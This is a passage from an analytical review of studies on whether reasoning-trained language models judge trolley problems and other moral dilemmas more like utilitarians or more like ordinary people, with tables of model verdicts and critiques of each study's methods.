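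On the impersonal prompt, the models divide differently, with the two mini models calling the push permissible much more often than the two larger ones. Among the standard models, GPT-4o-mini did so 92% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini did so 53% of the time and o3 only 9%. In large surveys that used the same question, about one in six people said that pushing is permissible. GPT-4o and o3 are close to that rate, while the mini models are far above it.

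GPT-4o-mini's answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because one can think an act permissible without advising it. o3's answers are harder to reconcile, because anything one should do must also be permissible. It told the user to push 43% of the time when the prompt described the case, but called pushing permissible only 9% of the time when the prompt named it. The most likely explanation is that describing the case instead of naming it changes the answer, perhaps because the name triggers the textbook verdict. Himmelreich didn't try a prompt that describes the footbridge case and asks whether the push is permissible, which would help to separate the effect of the description from that of the question.

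These results also show that it is risky to guess how a model would have answered if it hadn't refused. When Himmelreich reversed the order of the options, o3-mini's refusals fell by 34 percentage points, its noes rose by 34 points and its yeses didn't change, which suggests that it would have answered no. But when he described the case, the refusals disappeared and most of the additional answers were yeses.

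Himmelreich writes that in the footbridge case the reasoning models approve more often than the standard ones, except for GPT-4o-mini on the impersonal prompt. Another exception is the larger experiment with the original wording, where GPT-4o-mini answered yes 7.7% of the time and o3-mini 3.4%, though o3-mini's refusals make this comparison nearly worthless. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from the described prompt and from o1-mini's results in the original study.

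### The same model nine days later

Himmelreich also happened to find that GPT-4o answered yes to the original switch prompt 30.3% of the time on March 5 but 14% on March 14. The prompt, the settings and the model version reported by OpenAI's system were the same on both days.

Something seems to have changed between the two days, since sampling noise is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 percentage points. If the true rate of yes answers is 30%, the rate in samples of 100 replies typically varies by about 4.6 points. The rate was also steady during the first session, staying between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 requests.

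Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer. Non-answers made up 28% of its replies in the original study, 49% on March 5 and 69% on March 14. Among clear answers, the yes rate was 57%, then 59%, then 45%. The last figure comes from only 31 replies, so it is compatible with no change in how much GPT-4o favored pulling the lever.

This pattern would fit Himmelreich's suggestion that OpenAI had changed a safety filter that operates outside the model's weights, but he can't rule out other changes to the systems that run the model. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to each reply, which identifies the configuration that produced it. Himmelreich hadn't recorded these codes, so he couldn't check, and he recommends that future researchers record them.

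Because of this drift, a researcher who tested a standard model on March 5 and a slightly different one on March 14 could have mistaken the 16-point gap for a difference between the models. Testing all the models in the same period and repeating the test later would reduce this risk. Himmelreich's main comparisons largely avoid it because he collected the replies for each experiment on a single day.

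### What differs besides reasoning

Even with perfect prompts and stable systems, GPT-4o would differ from o1-mini and o3-mini in more than reasoning. Size may be one difference, though OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. GPT-4o is the larger of OpenAI's two standard models in these experiments, and both studies compared it with a reasoning model from the mini range. The results on the impersonal footbridge prompt would fit an effect of size at least as well as an effect of reasoning, though four models are too few to establish either. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini would be closer in size, but which one approves of the push more often depends on the wording. o3-mini approves much more often when the prompt describes the case, and GPT-4o-mini approves more often when the prompt asks about permissibility.

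The models also differ in safety training. On identical footbridge prompts, the reasoning model o1-mini refused 33.1% of the time and said yes 40.1% of the time, while o3-mini, also a reasoning model, refused 88.5% of the time and said yes 3.4% of the time. This 37-point gap in yes rates is nearly as large as the 40-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini that first suggested a utilitarian turn. OpenAI's choices about what its models should refuse could easily produce a gap of this size, and so could a change to a filter outside the model.

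Himmelreich also couldn't see how the reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, reached their answers, only that they gave different verdicts, because OpenAI's interface didn't return their reasoning.

When Engel and colleagues gave models 41 dilemmas without telling them which moral principle to follow, GPT-4, an older standard model, chose to intervene in 79% of replies and o3-mini in 76%. If reasoning training generally made OpenAI's models more utilitarian, o3-mini should have intervened more often than GPT-4. Both figures count abstentions as not intervening, so they understate how often the models favored intervening when they did choose.

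The difference between the two models also depended on the case. Without such an instruction, GPT-4 chose to push the man off the footbridge only about 6% of the time. o3-mini was more willing to push, and only the instruction to follow a deontological principle made it refuse every time. The pattern reversed in the case of the surgeon and the five patients, where GPT-4 consistently chose to operate and o3-mini declined 72% of the time. The reasoning model was closer to common sense here. This result is tentative, because Engel and colleagues gave o3-mini each dilemma only 25 times. They also added a line such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients" to the cases without trolleys. GPT-4 may have responded to the lever and paid too little attention to the surgery. If so, o3-mini mostly avoided the same mistake.

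### Models that share a base

A better comparison would use a standard model and a reasoning model built from the same base model, meaning one trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions or reason. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) comes close by comparing six reasoning models with their most similar standard counterparts. Anyone can download the weights of all these models.

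Their dilemmas resemble those of the original Moral Machine. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups vary in age, gender, fitness and social status, and each contains one to five people. The researchers score the model on the dilemmas where the groups differ in size, from 0 if it always saves the smaller group to 1 if it always saves the larger one. Choosing at random would give about 0.5.

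The reasoning model scored higher in all six pairs. Two of the pairs are the same Qwen 3 models with thinking turned on and off, so they show the effect of a setting rather than of training. The other four are:

| Standard model | Score | Reasoning-trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.99 |
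| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.77 | QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.94 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 |

Across all six pairs, the difference is narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). Size can't explain it, because the models in each pair are similar in size. The mere presence of reasoning can't explain it either, because Samway and colleagues told the standard models to think step by step before deciding. The study therefore compares prompted reasoning with reasoning learned in training, which makes it better evidence of an effect of training than the comparison between GPT-4o and o1-mini.

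Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models better at numerical trade-offs. That can't directly explain the gains in the two Llama pairs, which are the largest, because DeepSeek produced the reasoning model in each pair by training Llama to imitate R1's written answers. Those models could have learned R1's tendency to save the larger group along with its style of reasoning.

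The gains are also largest where the standard model did worst. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, not much better than chance, while DeepSeek V3 already scored 0.94 and had little room to improve. A small model that chooses almost at random may just be failing to process all the details. If reasoning training helps it account for the fact that one group has five people and the other has one, its score will rise even if its values stay the same.

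Other kinds of training can raise the score too. Samway and colleagues tested several models that weren't reasoning-trained before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor answers like those that people or other models have preferred. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for OLMo 2 13B, from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B and from 0.50 to 0.62 for Instella 3B. The two models in a pair may also differ in this kind of training, so comparing models with the same base doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning to reason.

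When a model refused to answer or ignored the required format, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to a limit of ten attempts in total. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so the repeated asking probably had less effect here than it would have had on o3-mini's footbridge replies. Still, the scores describe what the models choose when pressed for an answer.

There is still little evidence on how models from companies other than OpenAI judge the two standard cases. The five models Madur tested, from several companies, all approved of pulling the lever in the switch case, so the agreement Himmelreich found among OpenAI's models seems to extend to other companies' models. Himmelreich also sent the original prompts to 16 models from four companies, but his paper analyzes only the OpenAI results.

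*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* covers trolley problems, taboo dilemmas and conflicts between principles for AI systems. It reports that standard models come closer to human intuitions, while reasoning models tend to favor "consequentialist or rule-based choices". This suggests that reasoning models move away from intuition, but not specifically toward utilitarianism, because a rule-based choice can mean refusing to make the sacrifice.

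The matched pairs don't show whether reasoning training weakens the prohibition on pushing someone off the footbridge. In Samway and colleagues' dilemmas, someone dies whichever way the car goes, and the model never has to use one person's body to save the others. Saving the larger group is therefore much like pulling the lever, which most people accept. Testing the prohibition would require giving the same pairs a description of a footbridge case, preferably asking both what one should do and what is permissible.

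## Whether reasoning-trained models agree more with human answers

A model that starts to give more utilitarian answers may move closer to most people's views or further from them, depending on the case. In trolley problems, most people would pull the lever, but most say that pushing someone off the bridge is not permissible. Researchers therefore have to compare models with people on each case separately. Many studies of reasoning can't do this because they have no human answers. Madur, for example, wrote his 100 scenarios himself and left human-labelled ones to later work.

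### Unusual trolley problems

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts with the public's on 27 scenarios from Absurd Trolley Problems, a browser game by Neal Agarwal. The first level is the switch case, and later levels are stranger. On one, the player can give up their life savings to save five people, and on another they can divert a trolley from five lobsters to a cat. Players have cast between 7 and 15 million votes on each level.

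The models came from six companies and were current in mid-2025. The researchers count 14 models, but their table of verdicts has 15 columns. Nine columns are for reasoning models: OpenAI's o4-mini, o3 and o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 Mini, and the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other six are for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Grok-3, and the non-reasoning versions of Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini.

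The researchers told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer yes or no before explaining its answer. The non-reasoning models therefore gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers collected only one answer for each combination of model, scenario and framing, so it is unknown how much a model's answers would vary if the same prompt were repeated.

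Ding and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more decisive but doesn't reliably bring them closer to human consensus. Even the models closest to the public matched the majority only 59% of the time. The paper doesn't report overall agreement rates for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but they can be calculated from its table of verdicts. In the 20 of 27 scenarios where the table marks the public's answer as settled, reasoning models agreed with the public in 92 of 180 verdicts (51%) and non-reasoning models in 66 of 120 (55%).

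Small changes to the analysis nearly eliminate this difference, so it doesn't mean much. Leaving out one scenario, Level 15, makes the rates 52% and 53%. Another table in the paper lists Grok-3 with the reasoning models and Grok-3 Mini with the others, and under that grouping both rates are 53%. The three models that appear in both groups also performed about the same with and without reasoning. Of the 20 scenarios, Sonnet matched the public on 10 either way, Qwen on 10 with reasoning and 11 without, and Gemini on 11 with and 12 without.

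Someone who pulled the lever every time would have matched the public on 14 of the 20 scenarios, while no model in either group matched it on more than 12.

The groups diverged most on these five levels:

| Level | Reasoning models that pulled | Non-reasoning models that pulled | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 | Majority against pulling |
| 8, "Sleeping" | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 49% pull |
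| 17 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 6 | Unsettled |
| 10, "Mercy" | 5 of 9 | 1 of 6 | 72% pull |
| 23, "Citizens" | 1 of 9 | 3 of 6 | 82% pull |

The reasoning models were closer to the public's answers on "Mercy" and further from them on "Citizens" and Level 15. In "Citizens", the trolley is heading for a good citizen, and pulling the lever would kill a criminal instead. One person dies either way, so counting lives can't explain the reasoning models' reluctance to pull the lever.

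The other four levels are harder to interpret because the paper's list of scenarios skips Levels 13 to 17 and describes several others incorrectly. The user jacobinathanialpeterson has posted an unofficial copy of the game's code on Hugging Face. In that copy, "Sleeping" sets five sleepers who won't feel pain against one person who is wide awake. In "Mercy", the lever only speeds up the trolley, which might make five deaths less painful, but in the paper's list it kills the player's mother. The models probably saw the game's wording, since the paper's results mention a cat and its appendix mentions a $500,000 bribe, both of which appear in the game but not in the list. If they saw the list's wording instead, they voted on different dilemmas from the game's on those levels.

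Ding and colleagues also repeated every scenario under nine framings, each an instruction to be guided by a particular moral outlook. Without a framing, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time. The rate rose to 82% under utilitarianism, 80% under virtue ethics and 76% under altruism. It stayed within five points of the original under fairness (67%), deontology (63%) and egoism (61%), and fell to 44% under "safety first", 37% under obedience to the law and 31% under family loyalty.

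The researchers measured how far the models' answers were from the public's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.76 without a framing, and ranged from 0.68 under fairness to 0.82 under utilitarianism. The framings therefore changed how often the models pulled the lever far more than how closely their answers matched the public's. These averages combine both kinds of model, so they can't be used to tell whether reasoning makes a model easier to steer.

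### What an online vote can stand for

In the game's version of the switch case, 73% of votes are for pulling the lever, which is close to survey results. This suggests that when the majority is large, the votes are a reasonable guide to what many people would choose. Like the Moral Machine, the game has players choose what they would do, so the votes don't measure what players consider permissible.

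The votes also come from people who chose to play, not from a sample of any population. One person can vote many times, because the game's code records a vote with every choice and lets players start over. The first of the 27 levels has 15.3 million votes and the last has 6.9 million, so the later results come mostly from people who enjoyed the game enough to continue. The large number of votes makes random error tiny but doesn't correct these biases.

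Some players may not have answered seriously. Agarwal told Motherboard that he finds the trolley problem funny because it turns thousands of years of philosophical debate into a yes-or-no question. His game ends by congratulating players on solving philosophy and giving them their "kill count", which may encourage some people to try for a high count.

Ding and colleagues' handling of the votes adds uncertainty. They treat a 49% to 51% split as unsettled on one level and as a majority on another. They also report public support for sacrificing oneself to save five people as 38% in one place and 82% in another. All 15 models chose self-sacrifice, so using the higher figure would raise both groups' agreement by five percentage points without changing the gap between them.

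### Self-driving cars and everyday conflicts

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides better evidence that reasoning models' judgments are closer to people's. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations on self-driving car dilemmas like those in the original Moral Machine. He generated 10,000 dilemmas by varying nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. The reasoning configurations, which include both reasoning-trained models and models with thinking turned on, judged only the first 5,000.

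For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it, for example from elderly to young, changed the probability that the model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for each model (*m*₁ to *m*₉), and the original experiment gives nine for people (*h*₁ to *h*₉). The distance between them is

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²].

Larger models were closer to people, with *D* falling by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. Reasoning models were also closer than standard models of the same size, but mostly when the models were small. In Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning multiplies *D* by

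10^(−0.156 + 0.057 log₁₀ *S*),

where *S* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) in billions. Reasoning therefore goes with a distance about 30% smaller at one billion parameters, 20% smaller at 10 billion and 9% smaller at 100 billion. The advantage disappears at roughly 550 billion. The largest commercial models may be beyond that point, though their makers don't publish the sizes and Takemoto had to rely on estimates.

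The distance between a model's answers and people's can shrink for different reasons. A small model that chose almost at random may have started to respond to the details of the dilemmas, as with Samway and colleagues' pairs. A model with strong preferences can get closer if those preferences weaken. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that earlier work by Takemoto found exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences in models where people's answers were more mixed.

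The advantage is concentrated in small models, so most of it probably comes from less random choices. With reasoning, the exaggeration that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes could even grow on one factor while the total distance from human answers shrinks. The number of people is only one of the nine factors, so Takemoto's result is compatible with Samway and colleagues' finding that reasoning models more often save the larger group.

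In everyday conflicts, reasoning and standard models differ little in how closely they agree with people. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dispute, they compared how often commenters found the behavior acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. The average gap was 23 percentage points for o1 and 24 for o3-mini, both reasoning models, and 25 for GPT-4o-mini, a standard model from the same company. Standard models from other companies had gaps of 29 to 34 points, so the gap varied more by company than by whether the model reasoned.

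Those figures come from a setting that lets a model's answers vary. With randomness set to zero, the gaps were 29, 30 and 34 points, a somewhat larger advantage for the reasoning models. All the models did worst where people disagreed most. When commenters split almost evenly, even the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

Reasoning might instead make models resemble people who have thought for longer. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) offers a rough comparison of models with two sets of human votes on 100 dilemmas, labelled System 1 and System 2 after psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. The models agreed with the System 1 votes on 62% to 88% of the dilemmas and with the System 2 votes about as often, so there is no sign that they resemble reflective people in particular.

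### Accepting harm and impartial concern

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separates two attitudes that a trolley verdict mixes together. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, and impartial beneficence is the view that one should help everyone equally, even when that requires personal sacrifice. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

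*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave these statements to 15 older models and compared their answers with those of 282 members of the public. The public averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. GPT-4 scored almost the same on the first (3.64) but much lower on the second (2.04). Most of the other models also rejected instrumental harm more strongly than people did, and many of the smaller ones endorsed impartial beneficence far more strongly.

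If reasoning raised GPT-4's score on instrumental harm from 2 to 3, it would agree more with the public but also be more willing to accept harm. Agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from being argued into harm.

It is unknown whether reasoning makes models agree more with human answers. Marraffini and colleagues told every model to reason before answering, so they had no direct answers for comparison. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses the same scale, but compares single models with groups of models that discuss a dilemma.

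### Recall of familiar cases

All 15 of Ding and colleagues' models pulled the lever in the switch case, but they may have been recalling the textbook verdict. Models may also have seen strange scenarios before, since websites have described the levels of Agarwal's game since its release in July 2022. For example, Know Your Meme's *Test Your Touch With Humanity In 'Absurd Trolley Problems' Browser Game* (2022) mentions the level where five people have tied themselves to the track. In the game's code, the person on the other track tripped onto it. The choice is between five lives and one, as in the switch case, but only 21% of votes are for pulling the lever.

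Of the 15 models, 11 still pulled the lever, including seven of the nine reasoning models. If the models were given the game's wording, they may have applied the textbook answer to a case that only looks like the original, or they may have followed a consistent rule that five lives outweigh one, regardless of how the five got there. The scenario can't separate these explanations because it changes a morally relevant fact along with the story.

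In 2024, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in templates that specified what caused what, creating new stories with the moral structure of familiar dilemmas. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily close a popular recreational space. The closure is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, and either avoidable or bound to happen anyway. Noor either does the renovation herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing it. These three variations give each of the 50 scenarios eight versions.

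The researchers collected ratings from 100 people on ten of the scenarios and gave the same ones to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Both the people and the models found the act less permissible when the harm was a means or was avoidable, so the models' agreement with people extended to stories they could not have memorised. However, the distinction between means and side effect, which matters greatly in the footbridge case, changed people's ratings by only 0.09 points. The researchers used mild harms, such as closing a park, because severe ones can mask the effects of other factors. These harms are far less serious than killing someone. Both models also predate reasoning training, so the study does not compare models with and without it.

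Generated scenarios can end up in models' training data once researchers publish them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) warns that this may have happened with the scenarios it took from Fränken and colleagues' collection and other published work. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) avoids this problem by using stories that were not online before the models' training data ended. The models' judgments still followed people's, even where people responded to the new stories in unexpected ways. These stories concern whether someone has broken a rule, such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant, so the result is evidence against pure recall in moral judgment generally, but not in sacrificial dilemmas.

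The larger studies also took precautions against memorised answers. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the Reddit posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. Takemoto argues that his factors can be combined in so many ways that models are unlikely to have seen the exact dilemmas. But the Moral Machine's general findings are famous, and a model could have learned from articles about them that people prefer to save younger people and larger groups.

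### Moving toward or away from common sense

Judging whether a model has moved toward common sense depends partly on the standard used, which can be the majority's verdict or the distribution of people's answers. In the large survey that asked about permissibility, 71% of respondents approved of diverting the train. A model that goes from approving in 71% of its replies to all of them gives the majority's verdict more reliably, but it no longer reflects the disagreement among people. The majority's verdict seems the more useful standard for someone who asks for advice once, since they will see only one answer.

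By that standard, a model that approves more often moves toward common sense in the switch case and away from it in the footbridge case. Suppose a model approves of each act half the time when it answers directly, and always approves of both after reasoning. Its agreement with the majority rises from 50% to 100% in the switch case and falls from 50% to zero in the footbridge case. The average across the two cases is 50% both before and after, which hides the fact that the model now always approves of pushing someone to his death.

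## Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Testing one model with its thinking mode on and off avoids the differences in size, training data and safety training that confound comparisons between models. If the verdict changes more often than chance would explain, the setting must be the cause.

However, the setting can change more than the amount of reasoning, so a difference between the two settings isn't always due to reasoning. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models, most of them at several reasoning settings. With thinking off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the options in the two dilemmas that involve a vet. With a budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, it refused none, although it typically used only seven of those tokens across the whole experiment. That little reasoning is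 unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic's system also added 29 tokens to the input when the budget was enabled, and Huang suggests that this addition may have affected the refusals.

### Five models on 100 scenarios

In May 2026, Madur published a comparison of five models from five companies, each tested with reasoning on and off. His 100 scenarios consist of 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about values such as loyalty and authority, ten cases in two wordings each, ten cases in three versions with different people, and ten current controversies such as predictive policing. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and 2,963 of the 3,000 requests produced a usable answer. Madur asked for a verdict, a confidence rating and a label for the ethical framework behind the verdict, followed by a few sentences of reasons. With reasoning off, a model would therefore normally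 give its verdict before writing any reasons.

For each scenario, Madur compared the majority verdict of the three instant answers with that of the three thinking answers. He did the same for the framework labels, which the models chose from six options. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Instant setting | Thinking setting | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Labels changed |
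|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort "none" | Effort "medium" | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | "Minimal" | "Low" | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | On | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | On | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

The settings are not equivalent. Gemini still reasons a little at "minimal", so its 1% may understate the effect of turning reasoning on. Madur meant to use each company's lightest thinking setting, but GPT-5.5 also has a "low" setting, which Huang used.

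Some of these flips could be noise. In the least consistent case, the three repeated answers disagreed on seven scenarios, which would produce at most about five flips by chance. DeepSeek's eight flips and Qwen's nine are more than noise would usually produce. GPT-5.5's six are borderline. Claude and Gemini flipped only once each, which is too few to show an effect.

This estimate is less reassuring for DeepSeek and Qwen than it looks, because Madur ran them, and Gemini, with randomness set to zero. At that setting, a model that leans 51 to 49 toward yes says yes nearly every time, so repeated answers can agree even when the model barely favors its verdict. Any extra text before the answer might change the verdict in such a case, whether or not it contains moral reasoning. To rule this out, he would have needed a third condition in which the models wrote a similar amount about something irrelevant.

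His published counts also show that reasoning mostly changed verdicts on scenarios where the models' instant verdicts already disagreed. The five models made 25 flips in total. Only four were on the 79 scenarios where all five had given the same instant verdict, and the other 21 were on the remaining 21 scenarios. Reasoning therefore changed about 1% of the verdicts in the first group and 20% in the second.

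The footbridge case was one of the contested ones. Gemini was the only model that departed from common sense in instant mode by calling the push permissible. Its only flip with more thinking was on a different trolley problem, so it kept this verdict. Madur doesn't report how many flips went from refusing a sacrifice to approving it, so his flip rates can't show whether reasoning made the other models more utilitarian.

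The framework labels give only weak evidence of an effect. DeepSeek labeled 43% of its answers utilitarian in instant mode and 48% with thinking, while the share it labeled deontological went from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5 used both labels slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models' labels hardly changed. None of these shifts is statistically significant.

Madur puts more weight on the finding that labels changed more often than verdicts in all five models, and concludes that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the answer. But labels were also less stable when the model answered again in the same mode, changing on four to 22 scenarios, compared with zero to seven for verdicts. More switching is expected with six possible labels than with two possible verdicts. Much of the gap between label changes and verdict changes could therefore come from noisier labels.

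### Agreement between the models

Overall, the models agreed with each other about as much with thinking as in instant mode. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 with thinking and 0.78 in instant mode, and the intervals around the two figures are nearly identical. One might expect more agreement with thinking if reasoning led models toward the better-supported answer.

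On the 21 disputed scenarios, however, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs formed by the five models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 agreed with thinking. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the increase (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. A test on the number of agreeing pairs gives *p* = 0.026, which Madur says would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in his analysis.

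Another problem is that he chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode, and some of those disagreements will have occurred by chance. Suppose four models always approve of an act and the fifth approves nine times in ten. On one run in ten, the fifth model dissents and the scenario counts as disputed. On the next run, the models will probably be unanimous, whether or not anyone has turned on reasoning. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look more ordinary when measured again.

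The same selection has the opposite effect on the other 79 scenarios. They were unanimous by definition, so agreement could only stay the same or fall. It fell on four, with Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.5 each dissenting alone on one. Three of these four scenarios were trolley problems.

Counting all 100 scenarios avoids this selection effect. The disputed scenarios gained about 26 agreeing pairs and the four new dissenting verdicts removed 16, for a net gain of about ten pairs out of 1,000, or one percentage point.

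Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of the gain on the disputed cases, since most verdicts were the same on all three runs. But the gain rests on only 21 flips, so a few unstable verdicts could account for much of it. A fairer test would use one set of instant answers to identify the disputed scenarios and then compare the two modes on fresh answers.

### Verdicts about different groups of people

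Ten of Madur's cases come in three versions that vary details of the people involved, such as race, religion, age or occupation. He counted a model as inconsistent on a case if its verdict differed between any of the versions. With thinking on, the number of inconsistent cases fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini were each inconsistent on one case whether thinking was on or off.

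Madur concludes that turning on reasoning is "a defensible default" where fairness matters, but ten cases are little evidence for that. The whole improvement consists of four changes from inconsistent to consistent across three models that judged the same stories.

Some of the inconsistencies may also not have been faults. In one case, a parent steals food from a supermarket. The first version describes an unemployed parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, the second a working-class parent whose paycheck is late, and the third a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. In instant mode, DeepSeek approved of the first two thefts but not the third, which counts as demographic inconsistency. Most people would probably agree with DeepSeek, because the third parent has no need to steal. If reasoning led a model to judge all three alike, it would get a better consistency score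 even though its judgment had become worse.

The measure also doesn't show which group gets the harsher verdict. A model that favors the rich in two cases gets the same inconsistency score as one that favors the rich in one case and the poor in the other, even though only the first model is biased against the poor.

### Which way the verdicts move

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the direction of change in two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. In each of their 302 basic scenarios, one of the two options breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They also wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. Each model answered each scenario 60 times, across several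 question formats.

Turning on reasoning changed the average probability of breaking the rule by at most 2.5 percentage points, with one exception. When the scenario spelled out the benefits, Qwen3-8B was 5.4 points less likely to break the rule with reasoning than without it. Spelling out the benefits raised its probability of breaking the rule by 17.5 points without reasoning but by only 11.6 points with it. If reasoning made models give more weight to consequences, the increase should have been larger with reasoning. GPT-5.1's increase was slightly larger with reasoning, at 6.2 points compared with 5.3 without it.

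The result is evidence against a general drift toward rule-breaking, but it doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages.

Huang's experiment gives results for each dilemma separately, and it includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Nearly all the answers date from July and August 2026. Each dilemma has a cost–benefit option, which breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and an option that follows the rule. These correspond roughly to the utilitarian and deontological answers. The models rated how acceptable each option was, in 24 differently worded questions, and Huang converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A model's stance on a dilemma is then

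*θ* = (average rating of the cost–benefit option) − (average rating of the rule-following option).

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the model prefers the cost–benefit option.

Ratings avoid the bias toward "no" that can distort answers to yes-or-no questions. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered "no", whether Huang asked if it approved of an option or if it opposed it. With an 8,000-token thinking budget, it mostly stopped doing this. An experimenter who asked only one of the two questions would have recorded many flips and might have mistaken them for changes of moral view. The same bias could explain some of the flips in Madur's study, which asked for a binary judgment in only one form.

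The next table compares each model without reasoning and at its highest tested reasoning setting on the 18 dilemmas in Huang's main analysis. The averages are calculated from the published stances. The last two columns count the dilemmas on which the model preferred the same option as most people in an earlier study, which has data for 17 of the 18.

| Model | Average stance without reasoning | Average stance with reasoning | Sided with most people without reasoning | Sided with most people with reasoning |
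|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 13 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 13 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 14 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.13 | 0.32 | 12 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.11 | 0.08 | 14 of 17 | 16 of 17 |

With reasoning on, all three OpenAI models moved toward the cost–benefit option, while the Claude models moved only slightly, if at all, in the opposite direction. Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote 656 tokens at its maximum setting, so a lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain its small shift. Turning reasoning on can therefore affect different companies' models differently, which may be why a study that averages over companies finds little effect.

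The shift in OpenAI's models seems too large to be noise. When Huang asked Luna the same set of questions again days later, its average stance changed by only 0.001. But several of the 18 dilemmas are versions of the same story, so they are not fully independent. The biggest shifts were on two versions of a dilemma about medicine, and leaving both out reduces the increases from 0.10–0.19 to 0.06–0.15.

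Moving toward the cost–benefit option did not usually take a model away from what most people chose. In the medicine dilemma, about 60% of people chose the cost–benefit option. In one version of it, Luna's stance rose from −0.02 to 0.51 with reasoning on, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from −0.28 to 0.66, so both ended up on the majority's side. In a lifeboat dilemma, only about a third of people chose the cost–benefit option, and GPT-5.5 moved from −0.19 to 0.33, which put it on the minority's side. Reasoning seems to have made these models more utilitarian in both dilemmas, but whether that brought them closer to the majority view depended on the dilemma.

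The counts in the last two columns are less reliable than the averages because some stances are so close to zero that a tiny change moves a model to the other side, and because the human majority on a few dilemmas was only about 55%. An increase from 14 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

The ratings are also not verdicts, but a shift in them probably means a similar shift in what the models would advise. Huang separately asked most of the models to say in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. The classified replies correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87 across the settings tested).

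### The amount of reasoning

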